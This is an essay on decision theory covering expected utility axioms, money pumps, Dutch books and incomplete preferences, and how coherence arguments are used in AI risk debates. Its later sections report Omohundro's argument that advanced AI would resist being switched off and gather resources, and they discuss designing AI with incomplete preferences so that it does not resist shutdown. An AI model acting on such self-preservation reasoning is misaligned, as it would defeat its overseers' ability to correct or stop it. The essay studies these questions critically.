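# Bounded Rationality and the Coherence Assumptions in Arguments about Rational Agents

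## The fully coherent agent and its four assumptions

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring. An agent is anything that selects among options, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Economists, statisticians and philosophers mostly work with one model of an agent, and people who write about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed it to reason about machines that do not exist yet. The agent in this model is coherent, meaning that its preferences and degrees of belief satisfy a short list of axioms. It also thinks without using time or other resources, starts with a complete description of its problem, and often deals with other agents of the same kind. No actual agent is like this, and research on bounded rationality examines what rational choice means for agents with limited computation, memory,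 time or information.

### Expected utility

A fruit grower must decide today whether to pick her crop early or leave it on the trees for another week. If she picks early, she is certain to get a fair crop. If she waits, she gets a full crop if the week stays dry and a ruined one if it hails. Her preferences are her ranking of these outcomes, with the full crop first, the fair one second and the ruined one last. Her degree of belief in an event is how likely she thinks it is, on a scale from 0 to 1, say 0.3 for hail and 0.7 for a dry week. Her utilities are numbers that express how strongly she prefers one outcome to another, say 100 for the full crop, 60 for the fair one and 0 for the ruined one.

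The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Waiting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, and picking early has 60, so she waits. If she thought the probability of hail was 0.4, the two options would tie, and at any higher probability she should pick early.

The figure of 60 means that she is indifferent between getting the fair crop for certain and taking a gamble that yields the full crop with probability 0.6 and the ruined crop otherwise. It does not measure money or pleasure. Only the relative distances between utilities matter, so her choices would stay the same if she doubled all three numbers or added ten to each.

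### The axioms behind the formula

Why should anyone weigh outcomes in this way? The classic answer is a representation theorem, a proof that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published theirs in 1944. Its objects are prospects, which are lists of outcomes with known probabilities, such as an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out a version of the axioms that comes, in plain words, to this:

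- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks P at least as high as Q, and Q at least as high as R, it ranks P at least as high as R.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers P to Q and Q to R, then some gamble between P and R is exactly as good to it as Q. (This is how the grower's fair crop got its 60.)
- Independence: if the agent mixes P and Q with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, its ranking of the two does not change.

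If all four assumptions hold, there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers P to Q exactly when V(P) ≥ V(Q), where V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), the x's are P's outcomes and the p's are their probabilities. The proof does not require the agent to calculate this sum or to have any numbers in its head.

Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives a slightly altered version of a problem by the economist Maurice Allais. Most subjects prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with every chance of winning cut in half. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference implies that u($1 million) is greater than 0.9 × u($5 million) and the second implies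 that it is smaller, so no utility function fits both.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's probabilities are given in advance, as at a roulette table. The statistician Leonard Savage dropped that restriction in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His framework has states, outcomes and acts. States are the ways the world might turn out, exactly one of which is true. Outcomes are what the agent cares about. An act is a function from states to outcomes, so it fixes what the agent gets in each state. The grower's problem can be written in this form as a small table.

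| Act | Dry week | Hail |
|---|---|---|
| Pick early | fair crop (60) | fair crop (60) |
| Wait | full crop (100) | ruined crop (0) |

Savage starts with only an agent's preferences among acts. He proved that if those preferences satisfy his axioms, they determine both a utility function over outcomes and a probability for each event. The agent's degrees of belief are thus derived from her choices. If the grower would rather have a prize that she wins if the week is dry than the same prize if it hails, she thinks a dry week is more likely.

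### The four assumptions

Four assumptions stand behind the tidy calculation, and an agent can fail to satisfy any one of them while meeting the others.

1. The agent's preferences are complete and consistent.
2. Computation is free. This includes logical omniscience, the assumption that the agent is certain of every logical and mathematical truth.
3. The description of the problem is given. The right states, options and outcomes are in place before the agent starts to choose.
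4. Other players, where there are any, are rational too, and usually everyone knows that everyone is.

Completeness is the most questionable part of consistent preference. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, pointed out that someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige may have no common denominator for these qualities. That person may be unable to rank the jobs, which is different from being indifferent between them. If they were indifferent, adding €50 to one salary would settle the choice, and it often doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes completeness as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality, and theorists since the 1960s have built axiom systems without it.

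The assumption that computation is free is easy to overlook because it follows from the rules of probability and is not stated as a separate axiom. A coherent agent assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, however hard it is to prove, so it can never be uncertain about mathematics. Savage recognized that, to comply with his theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize. He suspected that any attempt to include the cost of thinking in the theory would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

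Agents cannot meet even the modest demand that their beliefs not contradict one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes philosopher Christopher Cherniak's example of a person with only 140 logically independent beliefs. Checking these beliefs for contradictions would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. The entry mistakenly attributes this to the number of pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The check takes so long because there are about 1.4 × 10⁴² ways to assign true and false to all 140 beliefs.

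Somebody has to draw up the table of states and outcomes before the calculation can begin. Simon learned this from a field study in Milwaukee in 1934–5, which he describes in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. They agreed on the aims of the programme but quarrelled constantly about how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. The textbook advice was to balance the marginal return on one against that on the other. They couldn't, because the works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance. Each had a different list of outcomes, so more computing power would not have helped either of them. Savage knew that his theory applied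 to simplified descriptions, which he called small worlds, and left open how to pick a good one.

The grower's expectations don't affect whether hail falls. But suppose the price of fruit depends on whether her neighbour also picks early. Her best choice now depends on his, and his depends on what he expects her to do. Game theorists usually resolve this circularity by assuming common knowledge of rationality: both are rational, both know it, both know that they know it, and so on. With this assumption, she can predict a good deal about what the neighbour will do. But the assumption may be false, in which case the best choice against a rational neighbour can be a poor choice against her actual neighbour.

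### Simon's objection

Simon's 1955 paper criticized the model of what he called "economic man". He noted that the classical rules require a chooser to assign a definite pay-off to every possible outcome, to rank all the pay-offs, and to know either what each option will lead to or how probable each outcome is. The rules leave no room for unanticipated consequences. Simon said there was no evidence that people perform these computations, or can perform them, in choices of any complexity. He granted that the unconscious might be better at them than the conscious mind, but saw no reason to assume so.

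In Simon's alternative, the chooser sets an aspiration level, the minimum that counts as good enough, then looks at options one after another and takes the first that meets it. The aspiration level rises if good options are easy to find and falls if they are scarce. Simon later named this procedure satisficing.

In one of Simon's examples, a homeowner regards $15,000 as acceptable and sells to the first buyer who offers at least that much. Simon granted the objection that a rational owner would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but he noted that offers often come one at a time, and the owner must answer each before seeing the next.

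Suppose the owner receives one offer on each of three days, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and has to accept whatever comes on the third day. An expected utility maximiser who cares only about the price works backwards from that day. The third offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day she should refuse anything lower. Waiting until the second day is therefore worth $16,000 on average, so on the first day she should refuse anything below that. Her expected price is about $16,667. An owner who simply takes the first offer of $15,000 or more can expect about $16,333. She gives up about $330 but doesn't need to know the probabilities, which a real seller seldom does. The loss is this small only because her aspiration level is sensible. If she had settled for $12,000, she would have taken the first offer every time, for an average of $15,000.

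Simon used chess to illustrate how much computation a player can save by not examining every continuation. He estimated that a middle-game position has about 10²⁴ legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each side. A player can instead look for a move that might lead to a clearly won position and examine only the opponent's replies to that move. When Simon tried this on two positions, he had to consider fewer than 100 lines. The trial was small, and it shows only how much search was needed, not how good the chosen moves were.

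Some economists answered that satisficing is a form of maximisation once the cost of search is included. George Stigler developed a theory of search along those lines in 1961, and Simon had already shown the formal equivalence. But Simon objected that an agent trying to search for the optimal length of time must estimate the costs and benefits of further search, in a situation that was already too complicated for it. This seems right as a point about procedures, but it leaves open whether an outsider, such as an engineer, can work out which procedure is best for a given machine, which is the idea behind bounded optimality.

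### A standard of rationality

LessWrong's *Bounded Rationality*, an entry on a forum where much of the discussion of AI and decision theory takes place, describes bounded rationality as a type of rationality. Its aim is to explain why some way of acting is the best, or at least a rational, way for a limited agent to act. The word "bounded" can be misread as a polite way of saying that people make mistakes, partly because writers use "irrational" differently. The economist Gary Becker called any departure from utility maximisation irrational, and Simon remarked that in Becker's terminology his own bounded rationality was irrationality.

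By the coherent model's standard, the owner who sold at the first acceptable offer made a $330 error, but by a bounded standard she made an error only if another procedure she could have carried out with what she knew would have served her better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise distinguishes theorists who respond to human limits by changing the standard, such as Simon, from those who keep the standard and record how people fall short of it, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky did in their work on biases.

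There is a respectable case for keeping the ideal. Physicists begin with frictionless planes and add friction later, and philosophers can likewise begin with a perfect reasoner and ask actual reasoners to come as close as they can. But many philosophers never make the equivalent correction and treat their findings about ideal agents as final.

One can also keep expected utility as an ideal without treating it as advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a comparison with Peano's axioms, which define correct arithmetic, although no sensible teacher would use them to teach a child. Expected utility could similarly define ideal choice, with a separate theory of what limited agents should do. In his early work, Simon did not reject expected utility as the ultimate standard. He insisted that how an organism should behave given its limits is a separate question from how to enlarge its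 powers.

### Where AI arguments use the model

The best-known use is by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. On this account, systems with goals will improve themselves, and self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions and act roughly like rational economic agents. Such agents will then protect their utility functions from change. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, applies the argument to a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so being off is very bad according to its utility function, and it will resist. It will also gather resources, since these help with almost any goal.

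Omohundro's argument depends heavily on coherence. He says that markets and natural selection remove only the irrationalities that some competitor is currently exploiting, whereas a machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for every possible weakness and remove it, provided this did not take too many resources. He thereby admits that computation uses resources, but then assumes in the talk that all AIs want to be rational. His argument also relies on the rationality of others. He allows that a system might add a taste for retaliation to its utility function and reveal this to its opponents to deter them, but this would deter only opponents who understood the threat and responded sensibly.

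Yudkowsky grants more explicitly that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems, even for a powerful machine. But people may be unable to spot the mistakes that such a machine still makes, and then it may make sense for them to think of it as if it were coherent. This claim is about what observers can detect. They still wouldn't know the machine's utility function, and if they can't see its mistakes, they can't say how many there are.

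Neither argument can rest on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem alone, because the theorem concerns agents whose preferences already satisfy its axioms. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's forecast, observes that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximiser. Both arguments also need a claim about exploitation. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales states the simplest version, which is that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will accept some series of trades that is sure to make it lose something it values, and that a sophisticated system is unlikely to be so easy to exploit. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump, and the equivalent series of bets a Dutch book.

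## How exploitation arguments are meant to force coherence

Each exploitation argument supports one axiom by describing a situation in which an agent that violates that axiom knowingly pays for something it could have had for free. These arguments are much stronger for some axioms than for others.

### A money pump

The standard victim is someone whose preferences run in a circle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean also offers an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). When the salaries differ by only $500, she chooses the better title, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But a $1,000 difference outweighs the title, so she prefers C to A. The dean charges $20 for each exchange.

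| Trade | Why she accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | $1,000 more salary | $20 |
| C for B | a better title for $500 less | $40 |
| B for A | a better title for $500 less | $60 |

She now holds the contract she started with and is $60 poorer. She still prefers C to A, so the dean can start again. The pump works only if she prefers each new contract to the one she holds by enough to pay the fee. Gustafsson assumes that for every strict preference, there is some fee small enough that the agent would pay it.

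This version is not very convincing, because the academic never looks beyond the next trade. Suppose the dean announces all three offers beforehand. The academic can see that if she held B she would pay to get A back, so accepting B would leave her with A and $60 poorer. She would rather keep C, so she stops after the first trade, having paid $20 for a contract she prefers to her original one.

Gustafsson replies with a different sequence of offers, which exploits even people who look ahead. The dean first offers to leave her alone with contract A for $20. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A at no charge, and if she refuses that, C for A at no charge. She knows the whole sequence in advance. At the last offer she would take C, so the middle offer is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A less $20 and B, and she prefers A even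 at that price. She pays $20 to keep a contract she already had and could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

Earlier pumps against far-sighted agents were flawed because they assumed that the agent would still trust her future rationality after making an irrational move. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this by using problems in which the move that backward reasoning recommends also ends the dealings. The academic pays at once, so the argument needs no assumption about what she would think after a mistake.

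The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that she could resolve to refuse all three offers, since an agent that can see the whole tree of choices need not treat each choice as if it were the only one. Gustafsson rules this strategy out with a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which holds that the rationality of an option depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, and not on earlier plans or on options that are no longer available. So when the dean offers C for A, she takes it because she prefers C. Without this principle she could keep her $20, but she would still have trouble deciding what to aim for, since she likes each of the three contracts less than one of the others.

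Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the money pump applies only to cycles of strict preference, not to other failures of transitivity. For example, a coffee drinker might be unable to taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but still be able to tell one from three and prefer three. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between neighbouring cups, so her preferences are intransitive without forming such a cycle. A dealer can't charge her for swapping cups that taste the same to her. Gustafsson has extended the argument to cases like this, at first by replacing the cups with lotteries, but the extended argument needs further premises.

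### A Dutch book

A Dutch book is the equivalent trap for degrees of belief. Suppose the fruit grower's degree of belief that it will hail this week is 0.6, and her degree of belief that it won't is also 0.6. A bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays €1 if it hails. By her own estimate €0.60 is a fair price, so she buys it. For the same reason, she pays him €0.60 for a ticket that pays €1 if it doesn't hail. She has spent €1.20, and exactly one of the tickets will pay €1, so she loses €0.20 whether or not it hails.

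If both of her degrees of belief were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from her instead. She would receive €0.80 and owe him €1. He can't profit in either direction if the two numbers add up to 1, as the rules of probability require.

Someone can construct a set of bets that guarantees an agent a loss if and only if the agent's degrees of belief violate an axiom of probability. Similarly, an agent is open to a sure loss over time if it responds to new evidence E by any rule other than conditionalisation, which sets its new degree of belief in H to its old degree of belief in H given E.

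Both results assume an agent that accepts every bet at the price its beliefs make fair, and that doesn't change its price for one ticket because it already holds another. A grower who compared the two tickets might well refuse the second. Even under these assumptions, the results constrain only beliefs, so the academic could have consistent probabilities and still have cyclic preferences among her three contracts.

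### What the theorems prove

A representation theorem shows that an agent satisfying certain axioms can be described by a utility function, whereas an exploitation argument concludes that an agent violating an axiom is exposed to a loss. Writers on AI have often combined the two under the name "coherence theorems", which are said to show that any agent that does not behave as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is never worse and sometimes better by the agent's own lights. These writers then argue that advanced AI systems will be expected utility maximisers because they will not follow dominated strategies.

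In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, reviewed the theorems people cite and concluded that none supports the first step.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What the argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over gambles fit an expected utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms | A link between breaking an axiom and losing |
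| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Representation results of the same type, with probabilities derived from preferences | The same link |
| Dutch book results | Sure losses go with degrees of belief that break the rules of probability or conditionalisation | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the structure of probabilities | Any mention of preferences or losses |
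| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that rules nothing out | A reason to expect complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest, because it connects dominated policies with expected utility. But it assumes the agent can already rank all the results of its actions consistently, so it doesn't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

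Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a paper that Omohundro wrote in 2007, a year before *The basic AI drives*. Omohundro tried to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities alone. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and so treated preferences without cycles as if they ranked every option. He also overlooked continuity, and for choices under risk he relied on an economist's argument that assumes every axiom except independence.

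Readers of the post objected to its title, arguing that coherence theorems do exist because the results in the table are theorems about coherence. One compared Thornley to someone who says there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the known ones rest on assumptions. Another said that any summary of a theorem in English leaves out some of its conditions. Thornley answered that people may use the label as they like, but that the theorems that fit a broad definition don't support the conclusion about AI, and no theorem fits the narrow definition that would support it. The critics are right that his definition is unusually strict. But a summary can't safely leave out completeness, because it is the condition that real agents most plausibly fail to meet.

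One critic also produced a small coherence theorem. Suppose that for every possible switch between two states of the world, there is a most that an agent would pay to make it, written A(w₁, w₂) for a move from w₁ to w₂. A negative amount means the agent wants payment. Suppose also that a dealer can't make money by taking the agent on a round trip, so the amounts around any closed loop never add up to more than zero. Then if A(w₁, w₂) and A(w₂, w₃) are both positive, A(w₃, w₁) must be negative, because otherwise the loop through all three states would have a positive total.

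This theorem does derive a fact about preferences from the absence of exploitation. Thornley accepted it but pointed out that it only excludes cycles, which isn't enough to make an agent a utility maximiser. For example, an agent might demand €5 to swap its tea for coffee and another €5 to swap back. Every round trip costs the dealer €10, so nobody can money-pump this agent, but no pair of utilities for tea and coffee yields both prices.

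### Preferences with gaps

The tea drinker is a little like Simon's job seeker, who cannot rank two jobs, even when €50 is added to one of them. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. In his example, a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg (A) and her long-lost wedding album (B). She prefers the egg with a dollar added (A-plus) to the egg alone, but she still has no preference between A-plus and the album.

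This test can fail. Someone might be indifferent between the album and each version of the egg, as the coffee drinker is between neighbouring cups, and still prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg without it. Those preferences would be complete but intransitive. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact conditions of rationality under which tests of this type reveal incompleteness.

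Suppose the woman has a gap and starts with A-plus, the egg and a dollar. A dealer offers her the album, B, for both. She doesn't prefer A-plus to B, so she may accept. He then offers her the egg alone, A, for the album. She doesn't prefer B to A, so she may accept that too. She now has A when she could have kept A-plus, and the dealer has her dollar. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump of this form in 1997.

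The academic's preferences required her to make each trade in the dean's pump, but the woman's preferences only permit her to make the trades in this one. She can protect herself by never choosing an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. She gave up A-plus to get the album, and A is worse than A-plus, so when the dealer offers A she refuses and keeps the album. She loses nothing by refusing, because she never preferred A to the album.

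Thornley proves that the rule never forces an agent to choose against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. It saw this choice coming, so it would not have turned down X if both Y and Z were worse than X. Now suppose Y is worse than X, so the rule requires Z. If the agent preferred Y to Z, then by transitivity Z would also be worse than X. Both options would then be worse than X, so the agent would not have turned X down, which contradicts the assumption that it did.

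An agent that doesn't know what offers are coming can still do badly, whether or not its preferences are complete. In both cases, the cause is the agent's lack of knowledge rather than its preferences.

Gustafsson defends the other three axioms with money pumps too, but in each case he takes completeness for granted. (He says his argument for continuity is only almost a money pump.) If no money pump establishes completeness, these arguments don't apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

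### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

Gustafsson agrees that Chang's pump is a poor way to make money, since the dealer may end up having merely swapped an album for an egg. He therefore designed a pump that is meant to leave the agent no choice. Suppose that the woman has the egg and knows that the dealer will make her up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
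2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Exchange the egg for the album.
4. Exchange the egg for the album and pay $1.

She still can't rank the egg against the album when these small payments are included. She reasons backwards from the fourth offer, which she might accept, ending up with the album less $1. At the third offer she can have the album outright. Refusing could leave her with something worse than the album and couldn't get her anything she prefers to it, so Gustafsson argues that she has to accept. Refusing the second offer therefore leads to the album. She has no preference between the album and the egg less $2, so she might accept or refuse the second offer. If she refuses the first offer, then, she could end up paying $2 instead of $1, and again she couldn't get anything she would prefer. So she pays $1 for an egg she could have kept for nothing by refusing all four offers.

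A woman who follows Thornley's rule doesn't need these precautions. If she turns down the album at the third offer, she won't accept the album less $1 at the fourth. If she refuses to pay $1, she won't go on to pay $2. She can safely refuse the first offer, and she will end up with either the egg or the album at full value.

Gustafsson relies on Decision-Tree Separability to exclude this. He argues that an option that is no longer available is a sunk cost, and that only the remaining options should guide the choice. This has some appeal as a claim about what rationality demands, since it is unclear why someone choosing between two things should care about a third that she can no longer have. But the argument about AI is a prediction, and Thornley observes that it needs a different premise, that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they have given up. A system that keeps track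 of those options avoids losses and never acts against its preferences, so it is hard to see why becoming more capable would make it stop doing so.

The rule requires the system to remember what it has turned down and to look ahead. One reader of Thornley's post asked whether that memory might be better used for something else. This is a reasonable worry about limited agents, though maintaining a complete ranking of everything also takes resources.

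### Would an agent fill its own gaps?

In *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), Nau shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy a standard list of axioms except completeness, and so may have gaps, a set of expected utilities represents them. With completeness, a single expected utility would. One can think of the agent with gaps as a committee that prefers one option to another only when all its members agree.

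John Wentworth once argued that nobody could exploit such a committee. He later changed his mind, and *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the committee has a reason to turn itself into a utility maximiser. In the paper's example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
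| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about where anchovy ranks. This is the same pattern as with the egg and the album, with pepperoni as A-plus, mushroom as A and anchovy as B.

Suppose John and David have a ½ chance of having a mushroom pizza and being offered anchovy instead, and a ½ chance of having anchovy and being offered pepperoni instead. John would veto the first trade and David the second, so John's expected utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. Before they know which offer is coming, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. They would then end up with anchovy in the first case and pepperoni in the second, which raises John's expected utility to 2 and David's to 2.5. Both gain because they are as likely to eat anchovy as before, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom.

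The contract has also completed the committee's ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. If the second situation were twice as likely as the first, David would gain nothing by giving up his veto entirely. The friends could then use a random draw that cancels his veto only half the time, and both would gain again. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with such gaps are unstable because the agent can always do better by filling them.

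They present this as a sketch and list several weaknesses. The argument requires the friends to agree on how likely the various offers are. It also has them behave inconsistently, planning ahead when they sign the contract but considering only the current offer when they trade.

Thornley focuses on this inconsistency in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*. He argues that the friends lose out because they follow a bad rule of refusing every change that either of them dislikes. Under his alternative, the Caprice Rule, the agent discards any sequence of trades if another available sequence is better for at least one member and worse for none, then picks arbitrarily among the rest. An agent that looks ahead and follows this rule already makes the improvements that the contract was supposed to bring. If the agent doesn't look ahead, it never notices that it missed anything, so it has no reason to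 change.

He also questions whether filling a gap always helps. Suppose an agent can't rank A and B and faces one of two equally likely situations. In one, choosing B leads to an offer of A-plus, and in the other, choosing A leads to an offer of an improved B. If the agent can't foresee these offers and chooses A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for every p. Committing to A or to B therefore gains it nothing. It would reduce the chance of a miss only if one situation were more likely than the other.

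Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalises the defence and proves it. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable at the moment of choice and may pick any that was not strictly dominated earlier by another of those plans. He proves that an agent that reasons backwards with this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance events affect the results. Instead of transitivity, the proof needs only the weaker condition that the agent has no cycle of preferences containing a strict one.

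Petersen also considers whether an agent that follows the rule will gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, which he calls trammelling. He says this won't happen if the agent knows the whole tree of choices from the start. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay, and anyone watching can then predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean that it preferred hay. If unforeseen choices keep appearing, some trammelling can occur, but Petersen proves a limit to it under certain assumptions. If the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare options within a group but not across groups, its choice will stay arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups, however many choices it faces.

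A commenter on Petersen's article objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete, so the rule merely moves all the trammelling to the first moment. The pizza example partly supports this objection. Once the friends apply Thornley's rule to whole plans, they can no longer refuse both changes, because accepting both is better for each of them. They can still accept both changes, only anchovy, or only pepperoni. Each of these three plans is what some agent with a complete ranking of the toppings would do.

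An observer who saw the friends carry out one plan therefore couldn't tell them from a utility maximiser. If they faced the same problem many times, though, they might pick different plans, which a maximiser would do only if the plans were tied. Slightly improving one plan would break a tie, but it need not settle a choice between plans the friends cannot compare.

Some of Thornley's critics go further and say that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour, so an agent that behaves like a maximiser is one. Thornley replies that behaviour alone doesn't settle what an agent prefers. For example, an agent might pay to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money and has a reason to change, but if it cares about making that particular series of trades, it is getting what it wants. We have to specify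 what its preferences are about to predict what it will do next.

### Repairing the argument

Thornley and the critic who offered the small theorem agree that an agent behaves as an expected utility maximiser if its preferences are complete and transitive and it avoids dominated strategies. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz have given good reasons for an agent not to have cyclic preferences, at least if it considers only the options still open to it. The Dutch book results give good reasons for coherent degrees of belief. But money pumps don't show that a capable agent must have complete preferences, and Thornley's and Petersen's rules show that some agents with incomplete preferences are not open to a foreseeable loss.

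AI systems might still have complete preferences for some other reason. Wentworth and Lorell note that a designer or a training process might plan ahead on behalf of a system that doesn't, and fill the gaps in its preferences because this improves its results. Thornley concedes that training might do this and that he hasn't worked out how to prevent it. He wants to prevent it because he hopes to use incomplete preferences to build systems that don't resist being switched off. No exploitation argument can settle whether training fills the gaps, because that depends on how developers build AI systems.

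## Whether coherence implies goal-directed behaviour

Even if training fills every gap in an AI system's preferences and they satisfy all the axioms, the system may not be goal-directed. A goal-directed system chooses actions for their effect on future states of the world, whereas a coherent agent can have preferences about anything, including its own movements. Omohundro predicted that coherent systems would gather resources and resist being switched off, but his prediction is about systems that are goal-directed.

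### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows that any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function. An agent's policy is a rule that fixes its action after every possible history, and a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. For any policy, we can define a utility function like this:

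U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step. No other policy gets more than 1 at any step, so the agent maximises its total.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. If it jerks its left arm at noon on Tuesday, after everything that has happened to it so far, then U assigns 1 to jerking the left arm at that moment and 0 to anything else it could have done. The robot therefore maximises expected utility.

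The construction needs a small repair if an action can end the agent's existence, as a commenter who had co-written an earlier paper using it pointed out. Suppose the robot could run for 100 seconds, but a hammer will destroy it if it is moving during the third. If it twitches anyway, it collects 3. If it keeps still for that second, it loses 1 but survives to collect 99, so constant twitching doesn't maximise the total. Giving the agent 0 at every step after it first departs from its policy fixes this, because keeping still then yields only 2. Shah replied that he had been assuming the agent runs forever, in which case either version works.

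Shah's other examples are an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A" and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. A dealer can't exploit any of the three, because it is hard to say they have preferences he could frustrate.

These agents don't sound intelligent, and the usual worry is about superintelligent ones. Shah answers that an agent might have an excellent model of the world, and know how to bring about many results, without using this knowledge to choose its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but this follows from facts about people rather than from the agent's intelligence.

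Another commenter suggested that the twitching robot might also be dangerous, because it can't twitch if it breaks and so might seize resources to keep itself in repair. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to twitch as much as possible would be a threat. But a robot with a random number generator wired to its motors isn't trying to do anything, and it will break down without doing anything to prevent it. The two might twitch identically for years and differ only when something threatened to stop them.

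Shah makes a similar point about the claim that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, but mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. This error is slight but not catastrophic. The claim is more plausible for utility functions that are wrong about some broad concept, and those are the ones that produce goal-directed behaviour. Shah also expects that a system with a utility function written explicitly into it would usually be goal-directed, since the function would have to be fairly simple.

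### What counts as an outcome

The construction works because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves open what the outcomes are, and U is defined over whole histories. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives an everyday example of the difference this makes. A traveller pays an airline to take her to Paris and then pays it to bring her home. Like the academic whom the dean charged for exchanging contracts, she is back where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris.

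The academic could defend herself in the same way. Her preferences are circular if the outcomes are contracts. But if an outcome also includes the contracts she held earlier, holding A from the start and returning to A through C and B are different outcomes, and she may prefer the second.

Describing outcomes in more detail can also show that choices that seem to violate independence are consistent, as in Yudkowsky's version of the Allais problem. Subjects prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer the gamble on $5 million when both chances are halved, to 50% and 45%. These choices are inconsistent only if winning nothing is always the same outcome. But winning nothing may feel much worse after turning down a certain million than after taking a gamble that was likely to fail anyway. Suppose the utilities are 100 for $5 million, 85 for $1 million, 0 for an ordinary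 loss and −60 for a loss with regret. The certain million then beats the 90% chance by 85 to 84 (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 60), and the 45% chance beats the 50% chance by 45 to 42.5.

Philosophers call distinguishing outcomes in greater detail fine individuation. Without a limit on it, the axioms exclude nothing, because we can always redescribe an apparent violation as a consistent preference among more finely distinguished outcomes. We could allow only distinctions that it is reasonable to care about. Regret would probably qualify, and a taste for one exact sequence of twitches probably wouldn't. But we would then need a standard of what is reasonable to care about, which the axioms don't supply.

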